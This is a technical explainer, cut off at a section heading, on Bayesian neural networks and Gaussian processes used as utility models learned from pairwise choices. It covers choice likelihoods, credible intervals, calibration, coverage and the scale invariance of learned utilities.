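# Bayesian neural networks as utility models: uncertainty about learned preferences and when to trust it

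## How a neural network can hold a distribution over utility functions

A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options that a person prefers. Machine-learning researchers fit utility functions to people's choices in order to recommend products, guide experiments, or train AI systems on human judgements, where the learned function is called a reward model. An ordinary neural network fitted to choices yields one utility function. A Bayesian neural network instead has a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Each setting of the weights computes a different function, so the distribution over weights is also a distribution over utility functions. The spread among the probable functions measures how much remains unknown about the person's preferences.

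### How far choices pin down a utility function

*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) uses the example of an imaginary person, Alice, who compares room temperatures. There are 16 temperatures, from 10 to 25 degrees Celsius, and Alice compares 19 of the 120 possible pairs. For example, she prefers 19 degrees to 15, 15 to 23, and 12 to 10. A utility function u represents her preference if u(a) > u(b) exactly when she prefers a to b. On a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if her preference is asymmetric (she never prefers both a to b and b to a) and negatively transitive (if a is no better than c, and c is no better than b, then a is no better than b).

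That function is not unique. Utilities of 1, 2 and 3 for three temperatures describe the same preferences as 1, 2 and 300, or any other increasing transformation of the numbers. Economists call such a utility ordinal, meaning that only the order of the numbers matters, not the size of the gaps between them.

Choices among gambles reveal more about utilities than a ranking of outcomes does. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if someone's preferences over lotteries satisfy a few consistency axioms, there is a utility function u whose expected value ranks the lotteries. This function is unique up to scale and shift, meaning it can only be replaced by k·u + m, with k positive. Suppose Alice is indifferent between 15 degrees for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of 19 degrees and a 30% chance of 23. Then u(15) = 0.7·u(19) + 0.3·u(23), so u(15) is seven-tenths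 of the way up from u(23) to u(19), whatever the scale and shift. Cubing all the utilities would preserve the ranking of the temperatures but would usually break that equation.

Alice's 19 answers include no lotteries, and they do not even fully rank the temperatures. Nobody asked her to compare 19 degrees with 23, but her answers imply that she prefers 19, because she prefers 19 to 15 and 15 to 23. They do not imply an order for 19 and 20 degrees, and none of them mentions 17 or 18 degrees. A method that assigns a utility to 18 degrees must therefore assume something about how utility varies with temperature, and in a Bayesian model that assumption is the prior.

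### From comparisons to a posterior over networks

Let x be a numerical description of an option and u_w(x) the output of a network with weights w. With one hidden layer the function is

u_w(x) = c + Σⱼ vⱼ · tanh(aⱼ·x + bⱼ)

Each hidden unit j turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a smooth step, and the output layer adds the steps together. The letter w stands for all the a, b, v and c together. With fifty hidden units and one input, such as temperature, the network has 151 weights.

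People contradict themselves, so the model needs a probability for each possible choice, given the utilities. Random utility models supply one by supposing that noise disturbs each utility at the moment of choice and that the person takes whichever option then comes out higher. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the result is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a chosen over b) = σ(u(a) − u(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

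The function σ is the logistic function. Gaussian noise leads instead to the probit model, which *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Chu and Ghahramani, 2005) derives. Independent noise of variance s² on each utility gives their difference noise of variance 2s², so a wins with probability Φ((u(a) − u(b)) / (√2·s)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The two curves are nearly the same in the middle. For a utility difference of 2, Bradley–Terry gives 0.88, and a probit curve with the same noise variance gives 0.86. At a difference of 6, however, the chance of picking the worse option is about 1 in 400 under Bradley–Terry and about 1 in 2,100 under the probit, so one mistaken answer to an easy question changes a probit model's estimates more.

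Both likelihoods give utility differences a size, which ordinal preferences lack. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of a choice equal the utility difference, so differences are measured in units of the chooser's noise. Adding a constant to every utility doesn't change these log-odds, so no amount of choice data provides information about c in the network above. This limits what an interval over a single utility can mean.

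Huang, Filstroff and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Optimization Augmented with Actively Elicited Expert Knowledge*, build the comparison into the network. Two copies with identical weights take one option each, and the logistic function converts the difference between their outputs into a choice probability. A single network that takes both options together and outputs a probability can also predict choices, but it doesn't assign a utility to each option, and its structure doesn't force its predictions to be transitive. Benavoli and Azzimonti point out that such models need a lot of data to learn transitivity.

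The weights then need a prior, p(w), typically independent Gaussians centred on zero. Neal (1994), in *Priors for Infinite Networks*, observes that a prior over weights has no direct meaning and matters only through the prior over functions it implies. In Alice's case, large input weights aⱼ produce abrupt steps in utility, so that her liking for 19 degrees carries little information about 18, while small ones produce gentle slopes. Large output weights vⱼ produce large utility differences, which imply that she almost never chooses the option with lower utility. Because the scale of the utility determines how consistent the choices should be, Simpson and Gurevych (2019), in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds*, give that scale its own prior and learn it from the data.

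Bayes' rule combines the prior with the observed choices D:

p(w | D) ∝ p(w) · Πᵢ P(choice i | w)

Each setting of the weights becomes more or less probable according to the probability it gave to the person's choices. If one setting gave 0.88 to a choice and another gave 0.38, the odds shift toward the first by a factor of 2.3, and ten such choices shift them by a factor of about 4,400. The resulting distribution over weights is the posterior. Each draw from it is a complete set of weights, which defines a utility curve over all temperatures, including the two that Alice never encountered.

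### Reading intervals and choice probabilities off the draws

An analyst can compute a 95% credible interval for the utility of 18 degrees by taking, say, 1,000 posterior draws, computing u_w(18) for each, and discarding the lowest 25 and the highest 25 values. The interval is the range of the remaining values. Repeating this at every temperature gives a band around the average curve. The band is pointwise, meaning that the 95% applies at each temperature separately, and the posterior probability that the whole curve stays inside it is generally lower.

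Comparing two options takes more care, because their utilities can rise and fall together from draw to draw. Suppose option a has utilities of 5, 2 and −1 in three draws, and option b has utilities of 4, 1 and −2 in the same draws. The two ranges mostly overlap, but a's utility is exactly 1 higher in every draw. An interval for the difference therefore has to be calculated by subtracting one utility from the other within each draw.

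Choice probabilities follow a similar rule. Neal (1994), in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, describes Bayesian prediction as integrating the model's predictions over the posterior. In practice this means computing the choice probability under each draw and then averaging. Three draws for one pair are enough to show the effect:

| Draw | u(a) | u(b) | Difference | P(a chosen over b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
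| 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Mean | 1.33 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.66 |

The averaged probability is 0.66. Applying the logistic function to the mean difference of 0.83 would give 0.70, which is too confident. The results differ because the logistic curve flattens as it rises. Raising the difference from 1 to 2 adds 0.15 to the probability, while lowering it from 1 to −0.5 subtracts 0.35.

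With a probit likelihood and a Gaussian posterior, the average choice probability has an exact formula, which is the reason Simpson and Gurevych give for preferring the probit. They scale the noise so that the choice probability for known utilities is Φ(u(a) − u(b)). For uncertain utilities it becomes Φ(mean difference / √(1 + V)), where V is the posterior variance of the difference. A mean difference of 1 gives 0.84 when V is zero and 0.69 when V is 3. In this formula, uncertainty about the utilities moves the probability towards one half but never changes which option is more likely to be chosen.

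Averaged predictions can form a cycle even though each draw is a utility function and therefore ranks the options without one. For example, three equally probable draws might rank three options as a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, with utilities of 1, 0 and −1 from first to last. The averaged probability is then 0.53 for a over b, 0.53 for b over c, and 0.53 for c over a.

Nobody can write down the exact posterior for a network of useful size, and three kinds of approximation recur in work on preferences. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo simulates a particle moving over a surface defined by the posterior and records its positions as samples. Neal's *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, which uses the older name hybrid Monte Carlo, found it superior to simple random walks. Variational inference chooses a simple family of distributions, often with an independent Gaussian for each weight, and adjusts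 the parameters to match the posterior as closely as the family allows. An ensemble consists of several networks trained separately from different random starting points. Their outputs are treated as samples, although the training does not sample from a posterior.

### The reference case: Gaussian processes

An older method uses a Gaussian process to place the prior directly on the utility function instead of on the weights. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A kernel, a formula for the covariance between the values at two inputs, determines how smooth the functions are. Chu and Ghahramani use the kernel exp(−κ·d²/2), where d is the distance between two options. With κ = 0.25, the utilities of temperatures one degree apart have a prior correlation of 0.88, and those of temperatures nine degrees apart have practically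 none. From Alice's answers about 16 and 19 degrees, we could then infer a good deal about her utilities for 17 and 18, and almost nothing about 28.

With the probit likelihood the posterior is not Gaussian, so Chu and Ghahramani approximate it by Laplace's method. They find the most probable set of utilities and then fit a Gaussian whose spread matches the curvature of the posterior at that point. Finding these utilities is a convex problem, so any local optimum is also the global one. The probability that one option in a new pair is preferred to the other is again Φ of the mean utility difference divided by a standard deviation that includes both the noise and the remaining uncertainty about the two utilities. The main computation time grows with the cube of the number of distinct options and hardly at all with the number of comparisons.

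They tested the method on five datasets with known numerical targets, from which they generated the preferences. Each dataset had 100 to 1,000 training pairs and 20,000 test pairs. Error rates ranged from 12.1% to 17.8%, compared with 13.3% to 20.4% for a support vector machine, which outputs a ranking rule without a posterior. The difference was statistically significant on three of the five datasets. These error rates are evidence for the average utility function but not for the intervals, because the predicted winner depends only on the sign of the mean difference. The error rate would stay the same if every posterior variance were a hundred times larger.

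Neal's work in the 1990s connects this method to neural networks. *Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) gives the conditions: one hidden layer, a bounded activation function such as tanh, and independent output weights whose common variance is inversely proportional to the number of hidden units. The output is then a sum of many small independent contributions, so by the central limit theorem the prior over functions converges to a Gaussian process as the layer widens. Williams (1996), in *Computing with Infinite Networks*, derived the kernels for two kinds of hidden unit and noted that, paradoxically, an infinite network may be easier to compute with than a finite one. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) and *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) extended the result to networks with several hidden layers,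 and the 2018 paper adds that finite networks used in practice may come very close to the limit. According to *A connection between probability, physics and neural networks* (2022), the correspondence also holds for the posterior.

So a Gaussian process can be used to check a Bayesian network on a small problem. If a wide network with a comparable prior gives much narrower intervals than the Gaussian process on the same comparisons, the network's approximation to the posterior is probably at fault. The check is limited because the Gaussian process posterior, which is exact for regression with Gaussian noise, usually has to be approximated for choices. However, Benavoli and Azzimonti describe an efficient way to sample it exactly under a probit likelihood. The plain method is also impractical on large datasets because its computing time grows with the cube of the number of data points.

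### Uncertainty about the person and randomness in the choice

An averaged choice probability of 0.66 can arise in two ways. In the table above, the three draws differ on which option is better. If all three draws gave the same utility difference of 0.68 for another pair, the average would also be 0.66, but only because the person chooses inconsistently between two options of similar appeal. Variation among the draws is epistemic uncertainty, which further questions could reduce. The person's inconsistency is aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even if the utility function were known.

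*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that output uncertainty estimates, splits the variance of a choice accordingly. Code the choice as 1 if the person takes a and 0 otherwise, and let p_w be the probability of a under weights w:

total variance = variance of p_w across draws + average of p_w·(1 − p_w)

The first term measures epistemic uncertainty and the second measures aleatoric uncertainty. For the pair in the table, they are 0.045 and 0.179, so disagreement between the draws accounts for about a fifth of the total. For the second pair, the epistemic term is zero, so all of the uncertainty is aleatoric.

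The split between noise and uncertainty about the utility function depends on the model. In the Bradley–Terry model, the utility function is fixed and all the randomness is in the choice. Some reward models also add a noise term to the reward, which changes the split. Leaving information out of the description of the options changes it too. In the tutorial's example, Alice's favourite temperature depends on whether she is exercising, working or relaxing. A model with only the temperature as input would treat the resulting changes in her preferences as noise.

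### Four properties of stated uncertainty

People who call a model's uncertainty "good" may mean any of four things. The most commonly reported is calibration of the choice probabilities: among pairs for which the model gives a an 80% chance, people choose a about 80% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts n predictions into M bins by predicted probability and computes

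ECE ≈ Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |fₘ − pₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m, pₘ is their average, and fₘ is the share of cases in which the person chose a. Suppose 60 of 100 predictions average 0.9 and the person chooses a in 48 of them, while the other 40 average 0.6 and the person chooses a in 26. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. Either option in a pair could be labelled a, so *RewardUQ* counts every pair in both orders. On this doubled set, a model that always outputs 0.5 has an ECE of zero.

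Coverage is the share of cases in which a 95% interval contains the true utility, or the true utility difference, and it should be near 95%. Nobody observes a person's utility function, so direct tests of coverage need simulated choosers whose utility function the experimenter wrote. In theory, 95% intervals are guaranteed to have 95% coverage on average if the true function is a random draw from the prior, the choices follow the likelihood, and the posterior is exact. The average is over such draws, and real applications meet none of these conditions exactly. Calibrated choice probabilities cannot replace a test of coverage, because the two pairs with a probability of 0.66 would pass or fail a calibration test together, although the draws for one differ by up to 2.5 units of utility and the draws for the other are identical.

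Sharpness measures how narrow a model's intervals are. A model that returns the prior whatever the data has perfect coverage under the guarantee just described, but its intervals are useless. Among models with adequate coverage, the one with narrower intervals has extracted more information from the same choices.

Error detection is the degree to which stated uncertainty is higher on the pairs the model gets wrong than on those it gets right. It is the property that matters for deciding which predictions to distrust. *RewardUQ* examines it by calling a prediction confident when the intervals of the two options do not overlap, then counting confident and unconfident predictions among the right and wrong ones. Another measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher stated uncertainty than a randomly chosen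 correct prediction, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means no error detection.

A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its uncertainty is useless for finding its errors. Suppose one model gives its predicted winner a probability of 0.7 on each of 1,000 pairs, with intervals of equal width, and is right on 700. Its ECE is zero and its AUROC is 0.5. A second model gives 0.85 on half of the pairs, where it is right 425 times, and 0.55 on the other half, where it is right 275 times. It also gets 700 right and has an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.68. Someone who checked the second model's 500 least certain predictions by hand would find 225 of its 300 errors. With the first model, they would expect to find 150, whichever 500 they checked.

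## What a credible interval over a utility refers to: a two-attribute example

Suppose a person's utility depends on two attributes of an option, and the second counts twice as much as the first: u(x) = x₁ + 2·x₂. In *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble*, Wang, Branke and Poloczek (2025) tried to recover this function from comparisons, using a Bayesian neural network trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They use the example to explain why they rejected such networks for design problems in which a decision maker compares the results of candidate designs and an algorithm proposes new ones.

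Wang and colleagues used the model w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂, with an independent standard normal prior on each weight and a simulated chooser that never made a mistake. The posterior means of the weights quickly reached the right ratio, but the correlation between the weights across posterior draws was 0.75 after 20 comparisons, 0.85 after 40, and about 0.95 after 100. They take a correlation of 1 as the ideal, because individual draws would then have the right ratio too. Maximum likelihood, which finds a single best-fitting pair of weights, gave roughly the right ratio from 20 comparisons.

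They blame the prior, which treats the two weights as independent. Comparisons can reveal only the ratio of the weights, not their size, because weights of 1 and 2 rank all options the same way as weights of 10 and 20, a property called scale invariance. In their view, the posterior should therefore tie the two weights closely together, and it takes many comparisons to overcome the conflict with the prior.

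### Why the correlation can be low without a sampling failure

A choice of a over b means that w₁·(a₁ − b₁) + w₂·(a₂ − b₂) > 0, which rules out half the plane of possible weights. If the likelihood is noise-free, like the chooser, it equals 1 for weights that agree with every answer and 0 for all others. The remaining weights form a cone with its point at the origin, and the posterior is the prior restricted to that cone. Similarly, Benavoli and Azzimonti prove that when preferences are consistent, a Gaussian process posterior is the Gaussian prior restricted to the utilities that satisfy every comparison.

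When the two weights are independent standard normals, every direction of the weight vector is equally likely, and its length is independent of its direction. The posterior draws therefore spread evenly over the directions in the cone, and their lengths keep their prior distribution. So the independence of the weights does not move the draws away from the right ratio. A prior with a positive correlation would raise the posterior correlation, but only because it made some ratios more likely before any data arrived.

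For a cone centred on the true direction, the half-width determines everything else:

| Half-width of cone | Correlation of weights | Range of w₂/w₁ | Standard deviation of w₂ | Range of w₂ with weights scaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.3° | 0.76 | 1.15 to 4.6 | 0.59 | 0.76 to 0.98 |
| 10.7° | 0.85 | 1.3 to 3.5 | 0.59 | 0.80 to 0.96 |
| 5.7° | 0.95 | 1.6 to 2.6 | 0.59 | 0.85 to 0.93 |
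| 0° | 1 | 2 | 0.59 | 0.89 |

A correlation of 0.76 is therefore compatible with ratios from 1.15 to 4.6, all of which agree with every answer the person gave. A perfect sampler would return the same figure. The comparison with maximum likelihood is also uneven, because it compares a single estimate with a spread. The posterior mean, also a single estimate, had about the right ratio too.

Twenty noise-free answers would usually leave a narrower cone than the one in the table. If the options are drawn at random from a square, the boundaries set by the answers are spread almost evenly over all directions, and the average half-width after n answers is about 180/(n + 1) degrees. That is 8.6 degrees after 20 comparisons, 4.4 after 40, and 1.8 after 100, with correlations of about 0.90, 0.97 and 0.995. Cones as wide as those in the table would occur in roughly 15%, 4% and 1% of datasets. The posterior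 that Wang and colleagues sampled was therefore probably wider than the noise-free one, especially after 100 comparisons.

The most likely reason is the likelihood function, which Wang and colleagues do not specify for this experiment. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo follows the gradient of the log posterior, and a noise-free likelihood has no gradient leading back into the cone from outside, so they more likely used a smooth likelihood that allows for mistakes. Under such a likelihood, weights outside the cone keep some probability, and how much depends on the scale of the attributes. For two options whose utilities differ by 0.5, the probability of a right answer under the Bradley–Terry model is only 62%. Larger weights would fit error-free answers better, but a standard normal prior makes them improbable. In that case the prior does slow down learning, as Wang and colleagues argue, but because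 it implies too high an error rate, not because it treats the weights as independent.

They do not give the number of draws for this experiment either, but in another experiment in the same paper they ran 50 warm-up steps and kept 50 draws. In the first version of the paper, *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration by Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (2025), the plots of individual weights have a horizontal axis from 0 to 100, which may be the number of draws. If the true correlation were 0.90, an estimate from even 50 independent draws would have a standard error of only about 0.03, so a small sample is unlikely to explain a figure of 0.75.

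Running a different sampler on the same 20 comparisons could show what correlation a noise-free posterior has. Benavoli and Azzimonti use one designed for Gaussian distributions with linear constraints. From a point inside the permitted region, it draws a second point from the prior and traces an ellipse through the two. It then computes which arc of the ellipse satisfies every constraint and moves to a random position on that arc, so it never rejects a draw.

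### The one-dimensional network

Wang and colleagues then trained a neural network to learn the function √x + 0.42·sin(2x). The network had one input and layers of 100, 10 and 1 units, and each of its 1,221 weights and biases had an independent standard normal prior. After 100 random comparisons, the fit was poor and the posteriors of the ten weights in the last layer were almost the same as their priors. After 2,000 comparisons, the fit was good and the weights had moved well away from their priors. Wang and colleagues see this as further support for their explanation. They also found that networks trained with the same sampler did about as well as ensembles on four test functions when they observed the function's values directly, so the difficulty seems to come from learning from comparisons.

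However, the distributions of the individual weights are weak evidence of how much the data constrain the function. Suppose ten independent standard normal weights affect a function only through their sum, and the data determine that sum exactly. The standard deviation of each weight then falls only from 1 to 0.95. On a plot, each weight's distribution would look almost unchanged, even though the function would be completely determined.

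Hidden units are also interchangeable. Swapping two of them, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the function unchanged, so all ten last-layer weights have the same distribution in the exact posterior, whatever function the data favour. An analyst who wants to know what a network has learned should look at its utility differences across draws.

The poor fit after 100 comparisons is stronger evidence because it concerns the function itself, but it has several possible causes. Each comparison carries at most one bit of information, so 100 may not be enough to learn a curve with several bends. The prior may also be unsuitable. Unlike Neal's priors, it does not shrink the weights as layers get wider, so it gives very steep functions a high probability. The sampler may have failed to explore the 1,221 dimensions. Scale invariance is another possible cause, and the experiment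 does not distinguish between them. Running several chains from different starting points would test the sampler, and repeating the fit with smaller prior variances would test the prior.

The uncertainty band around the network's curve stayed wide even with 2,000 comparisons and a good fit. Wang and colleagues are surely right to point to scale invariance as an explanation.

### Intervals that more data cannot narrow

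In the two-weight example, if unlimited comparisons close the cone, the ranking of all possible options is known exactly and every draw has w₂ = 2·w₁. The length of the weight vector still varies as it did under the prior, and the 95% credible interval for w₂ runs from 0.20 to 2.43. The standard deviation of w₂ is 0.59, the same to two decimal places as in the other three rows of the table. Someone who looked only at this interval would conclude that the model had learned nothing after the 20th comparison.

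The zero point of the scale is just as arbitrary, because the constant that a network adds to every utility does not affect comparisons between options. In Wang and colleagues' network, this constant keeps its prior distribution and adds a variance of 1 to every option's utility, no matter how many questions the person answers.

An interval for the difference between two utilities does not depend on the additive constant, because the constant cancels when the difference is computed within each posterior draw. Suppose two utilities have posterior means of 1 and 0, standard deviations of 1, and a correlation of 0.9. Their separate 95% intervals are −0.96 to 2.96 and −1.96 to 1.96, which overlap for most of their length. The variance of the difference is 1 + 1 − 2·0.9 = 0.2, so with a Gaussian posterior its 95% interval is 0.12 to 1.88, and the probability that the first option is better is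 0.987. If the correlation were zero, the separate intervals would be the same, but the interval for the difference would be −1.77 to 3.77 and the probability would be 0.76. A rule that checks whether the separate intervals overlap, like the one in *RewardUQ*, gives the same result in both cases.

Benavoli and Azzimonti interpret Alice's temperature preferences in this way, by looking at where the posterior for u(20) − u(18) lies relative to zero. With 19 comparisons, the band around her utility curve is wide and the posterior has mass on both sides of zero, so the model cannot determine which of the two temperatures she prefers. With 40 comparisons, the probability that she prefers 20 degrees is close to 1, although neither dataset compares 18 and 20 degrees directly.

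The interval's width is harder to interpret. In the two-weight example with a known ranking, an advantage of 1 on the second attribute gives a utility difference with a credible interval of 0.20 to 2.43. An advantage of 0.1 gives an interval of 0.02 to 0.24. Under the model, the winner is certain in both cases, yet the interval is ten times wider for the easier choice. Benavoli and Azzimonti set the prior variance of the utility to 1 because noise-free comparisons cannot determine it. If they had set it to 100, all their intervals would have been ten times as wide, and the predicted choices would have been the same.

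### What fixes the scale under Bradley–Terry

The Bradley–Terry model, which measures utility differences in units of the chooser's noise, seems to solve the problem. Wang and colleagues point out that multiplying all utilities by 10 leaves the ranking as it was but changes the predicted probabilities considerably. They write the model in a more general form:

P(a chosen over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·(u(a) − u(b))))

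Here β describes how consistently the person chooses. Doubling β and halving all the utilities gives the same choice probabilities, so choices determine only the product of β and the utilities. The standard model sets β to 1, which fixes the unit of utility.

The unit of the fitted utilities depends on how noisy the answers are. Suppose someone answers the same questions twice, once in a hurry and once with care, and the careful answers have half the noise. The fitted utility differences will be twice as large for the careful answers, although the person's preferences have not changed. Likewise, of two people with the same tastes, the more consistent one will appear to have stronger preferences. If the answers contain no mistakes, the Bradley–Terry likelihood keeps rising as the weights grow in the right direction, and only the prior keeps the utilities finite.

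### Choosing a zero and a unit

Analysts can make intervals comparable by applying a convention for the zero, the unit, or both to each draw before they compute the interval. Centring subtracts the average utility over a fixed list of options. The interval then describes how much better or worse an option is than the list's average, so it depends on which options are on the list. Adding several terrible options would raise the scores of all the others.

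If we subtract the utility of a reference option, such as the product a customer already owns, the interval for any other option describes the gain or loss from switching to it, which is easier to interpret. The reference needs to be an option that the person has compared with many others. Otherwise, uncertainty about the reference's utility enters every interval, and the intervals are wide even where the model's ranking of the other options has little uncertainty.

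Neither convention sets the unit, but scaling each draw's weights to length 1 does. The last column of the table shows the effect, with the range for w₂ shrinking from 0.76–0.98 to 0.85–0.93 and finally to 0.89. In a neural network, the length of the weight vector isn't related to utility so simply, so it makes more sense to divide the utilities by their standard deviation over a fixed set of options. The drawback is that a draw in which the person is almost indifferent between all the options can no longer be distinguished from one in which the preferences are strong. Under Bradley–Terry, this rescaling also discards information about how consistently the person chooses, so the rescaled utilities no longer give correct choice probabilities.

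Wang and colleagues set both the zero and the unit of utility in their ensemble. For each network, they subtract the highest utility among the options the decision maker has compared, then divide by the spread of utilities over those options. If the networks disagree about which option is best, the zero falls on different options in different networks, which hides part of the disagreement.

Another solution is to collect data that carry information about scale. In one of Benavoli and Azzimonti's models, which goes back to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, Alice can also answer that she notices no difference. She does so when two utilities differ by less than some threshold, as in two of her 19 answers in their example. The threshold then serves as the unit, and the data provide at least some information about the size of the utilities in that unit. Choices between lotteries provide more, because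 they determine the ratios of utility differences.

### The interval as a degree of belief

On the most literal reading, a 95% credible interval contains the quantity with a probability of 95%, given the model, the prior and the data. This reading applies even after only three comparisons, and even to quantities that the data cannot determine. Decision theory uses the same reading. Someone who accepts the assumptions can average over the posterior draws to decide which option to choose or which question to ask next. Even the interval of 0.20 to 2.43 for w₂ is correct in this sense, because it describes what a person with that prior should believe.

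However, other people may not share the prior. An analyst who gives each weight a prior standard deviation of 10 would report an interval of 2.0 to 24.3 from the same unlimited data, and no further comparisons could bring the two analysts' intervals closer together. The reading also requires the draws to come from the stated posterior, which Wang and colleagues don't claim for their ensemble. They also trained a variational network, but they multiplied the term that keeps the network near its prior by 0.00001 to balance that term against the training loss. The network's spread therefore doesn't represent the uncertainty that the prior and a standard likelihood would imply. A wrong model of how people choose causes further problems.

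### The interval as a claim about coverage

A company that fits a utility function for each of 10,000 customers may not care about anyone's prior, and may instead want a method whose 95% intervals contain the true value for about 9,500 customers. Coverage in this strict sense must hold for every possible true utility function, not just on average over functions drawn from the prior. This standard is demanding, but checking it doesn't require agreeing with the prior.

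Under the conditions of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, a 95% credible interval is, with enough data, also approximately a 95% confidence interval, which contains the true value in 95% of repeated datasets. The theorem assumes that the model is correct and has a fixed number of parameters, that the likelihood varies smoothly with them, that the data determine them uniquely, and that the prior density is positive around their true values. As the data grow, the posterior then approaches a Gaussian centred on an efficient estimate, such as the maximum-likelihood estimate, with the same variance that the estimate has across repeated datasets.

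In a Bradley–Terry model with β set to 1 and a true utility difference of 1 between two options, the better option wins with a probability of 0.73. Each answer adds 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.197, to the precision (the inverse of the variance). After 100 answers, the interval is about ±0.44 around the estimate, and a standard normal prior on the difference supplies 5% of the total precision. After 10,000 answers, the interval is ±0.04 and the prior's share is 0.05%. In regular models of this kind, analysts can use the upper and lower quantiles of the posterior draws as confidence limits, as *Monte Carlo Confidence Sets for Identified Sets* (2016) describes.

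The theorem does not apply to the noise-free cone, because the likelihood there is a step function. The cone's half-width shrinks in proportion to 1/n rather than 1/√n, and the posterior over directions stays flat instead of becoming Gaussian. Coverage is still correct when the boundaries fall evenly in all directions, because the true direction is then equally likely to lie anywhere in the cone. The theorem also does not apply to individual weights in a neural network, because the data cannot determine them when units are interchangeable.

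When data can only narrow a quantity down to a range, the probability we assign to a credible interval and the interval's coverage remain different however much data we collect. Economists call this range the identified set. Suppose we set Alice's utility to 0 at 23 degrees and 1 at 19 degrees, and an interviewer asks her only two questions about 15 degrees. She prefers 15 degrees for certain to a gamble with a 50% chance of 19 degrees and otherwise 23, but she prefers the gamble if the chance of 19 is 90%. Her utility for 15 degrees therefore lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and repeating the questions would not narrow that range. With a uniform prior, the central 95% credible interval is 0.51 to 0.89. If the true value is 0.7, this interval contains it in every repetition, but the coverage is zero if the true value is 0.505.

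Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, showed generally that in large samples, the credible set made up of the most probable values leaves out part of the estimated identified set, while confidence sets extend beyond its edges. *Bayesian analysis in moment inequality models* shows that in one such class of models, the posterior vanishes exponentially fast outside the identified set but stays above a positive constant inside. The prior still determines how probable each value is within the range the data allow. According to *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012), its influence remains non-negligible as the sample grows.

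Reporting uncertainty about the identified set, instead of the value inside it, brings the two readings back together. In the procedure described in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), the analyst computes a posterior for the quantities that the data determine, such as choice probabilities, and works out the identified set that each draw implies. *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2022) recommends publishing such sets alongside ordinary credible sets, because in the limit they do not depend on the shape of the prior, although they may be wider than necessary. The gap also does not arise in every model. *Monte Carlo Confidence Sets for Identified Sets* finds that in another class of models, under flat priors, the sets of most probable parameter values cover the identified set correctly.

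Reporting the set also changes which questions an analyst can answer. *Bayesian inference in partially identified models* (2016) gives the example of whether the data are consistent with a variable having a positive effect on utility. In the table, a cone with a half-width of 14.3 degrees allows ratios from 1.15 to 4.6, so the second attribute matters more than the first under every utility function that fits the answers. Two analysts with very different priors would agree on that.

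Coverage has no meaning for the raw weight w₂ until someone chooses a unit for utility. The functions x₁ + 2·x₂ and 10·x₁ + 20·x₂ represent the same preferences, but the interval for w₂, 0.20 to 2.43, contains 2 and not 20.

### The interval as a signal of doubtful cases

An engineer who can check only 500 of a model's 10,000 predictions needs much less from an interval. It just has to be wider, relative to the predicted difference, where the model is more often wrong. If all the intervals are three times too narrow, the order of the cases stays the same and the engineer checks the same 500. Testing this doesn't require an agreed prior or a known true utility, because people's actual choices on new pairs show whether the model makes more errors in the doubtful cases. This reading is therefore the easiest to test on real people, but it offers no guarantee in advance.

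Testing this reading requires a suitable score. Wang and colleagues measured the quality of uncertainty by the average probability that a model gave to the option the decision maker preferred. Their ensemble scored highest, followed by the variational network and then a Gaussian process. They attribute the Gaussian process's low score mainly to scale invariance, since it still predicted the winner fairly accurately. However, this score rewards overconfidence. Suppose a model predicts the winner correctly in 70% of cases. If it always gives its predicted winner a probability of 0.7, it averages 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, but if it always gives a probability of 1, it averages 0.70. Multiplying all the model's utilities by a large number would therefore raise its score without making its predictions of the winner more accurate.

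Ranking pairs by the width of the interval for their utility difference can put the easiest pairs at the top, as in the example where the larger advantage had an interval ten times as wide. The share of draws in which the predicted winner has the lower utility is a better measure of doubt, because rescaling or shifting any draw does not change it. This share is zero for both pairs in that example, and 0.013 and 0.24 for the two Gaussian examples whose separate intervals look identical.

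## Learning an expert's utility function from 50 to 100 comparisons

Engineers use Bayesian optimisation when every test of a design is expensive. It uses a probabilistic model of the results so far to choose which design to test next, and a better starting model means fewer tests. Experts could improve that starting model, mostly by comparing designs. A materials scientist who can't compute a molecule's potential energy may still be able to tell which of two molecules is more stable. Huang and colleagues learned a utility function from such comparisons with what they call a preferential Bayesian neural network, an early direct use of Bayesian neural networks as utility models.

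### Two copies of one network

The two copies of the network, one for each option, share their weights, so an option's utility can't depend on which option it is compared with or on the order of the two. If the predicted probability that the expert prefers the first option is 0.8, swapping the options changes it to 0.2. The expert's answer about a and b also changes the prediction for a and c.

A single network that took both options as input would mix their attributes in its hidden units, so it would not produce a utility curve for the optimiser to use. *Deep Gaussian Processes for Preference Learning* uses the same paired structure to get utilities and choice probabilities from a Gaussian process model in a fraction of the usual time.

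### Fitting a distribution over 1,721 weights

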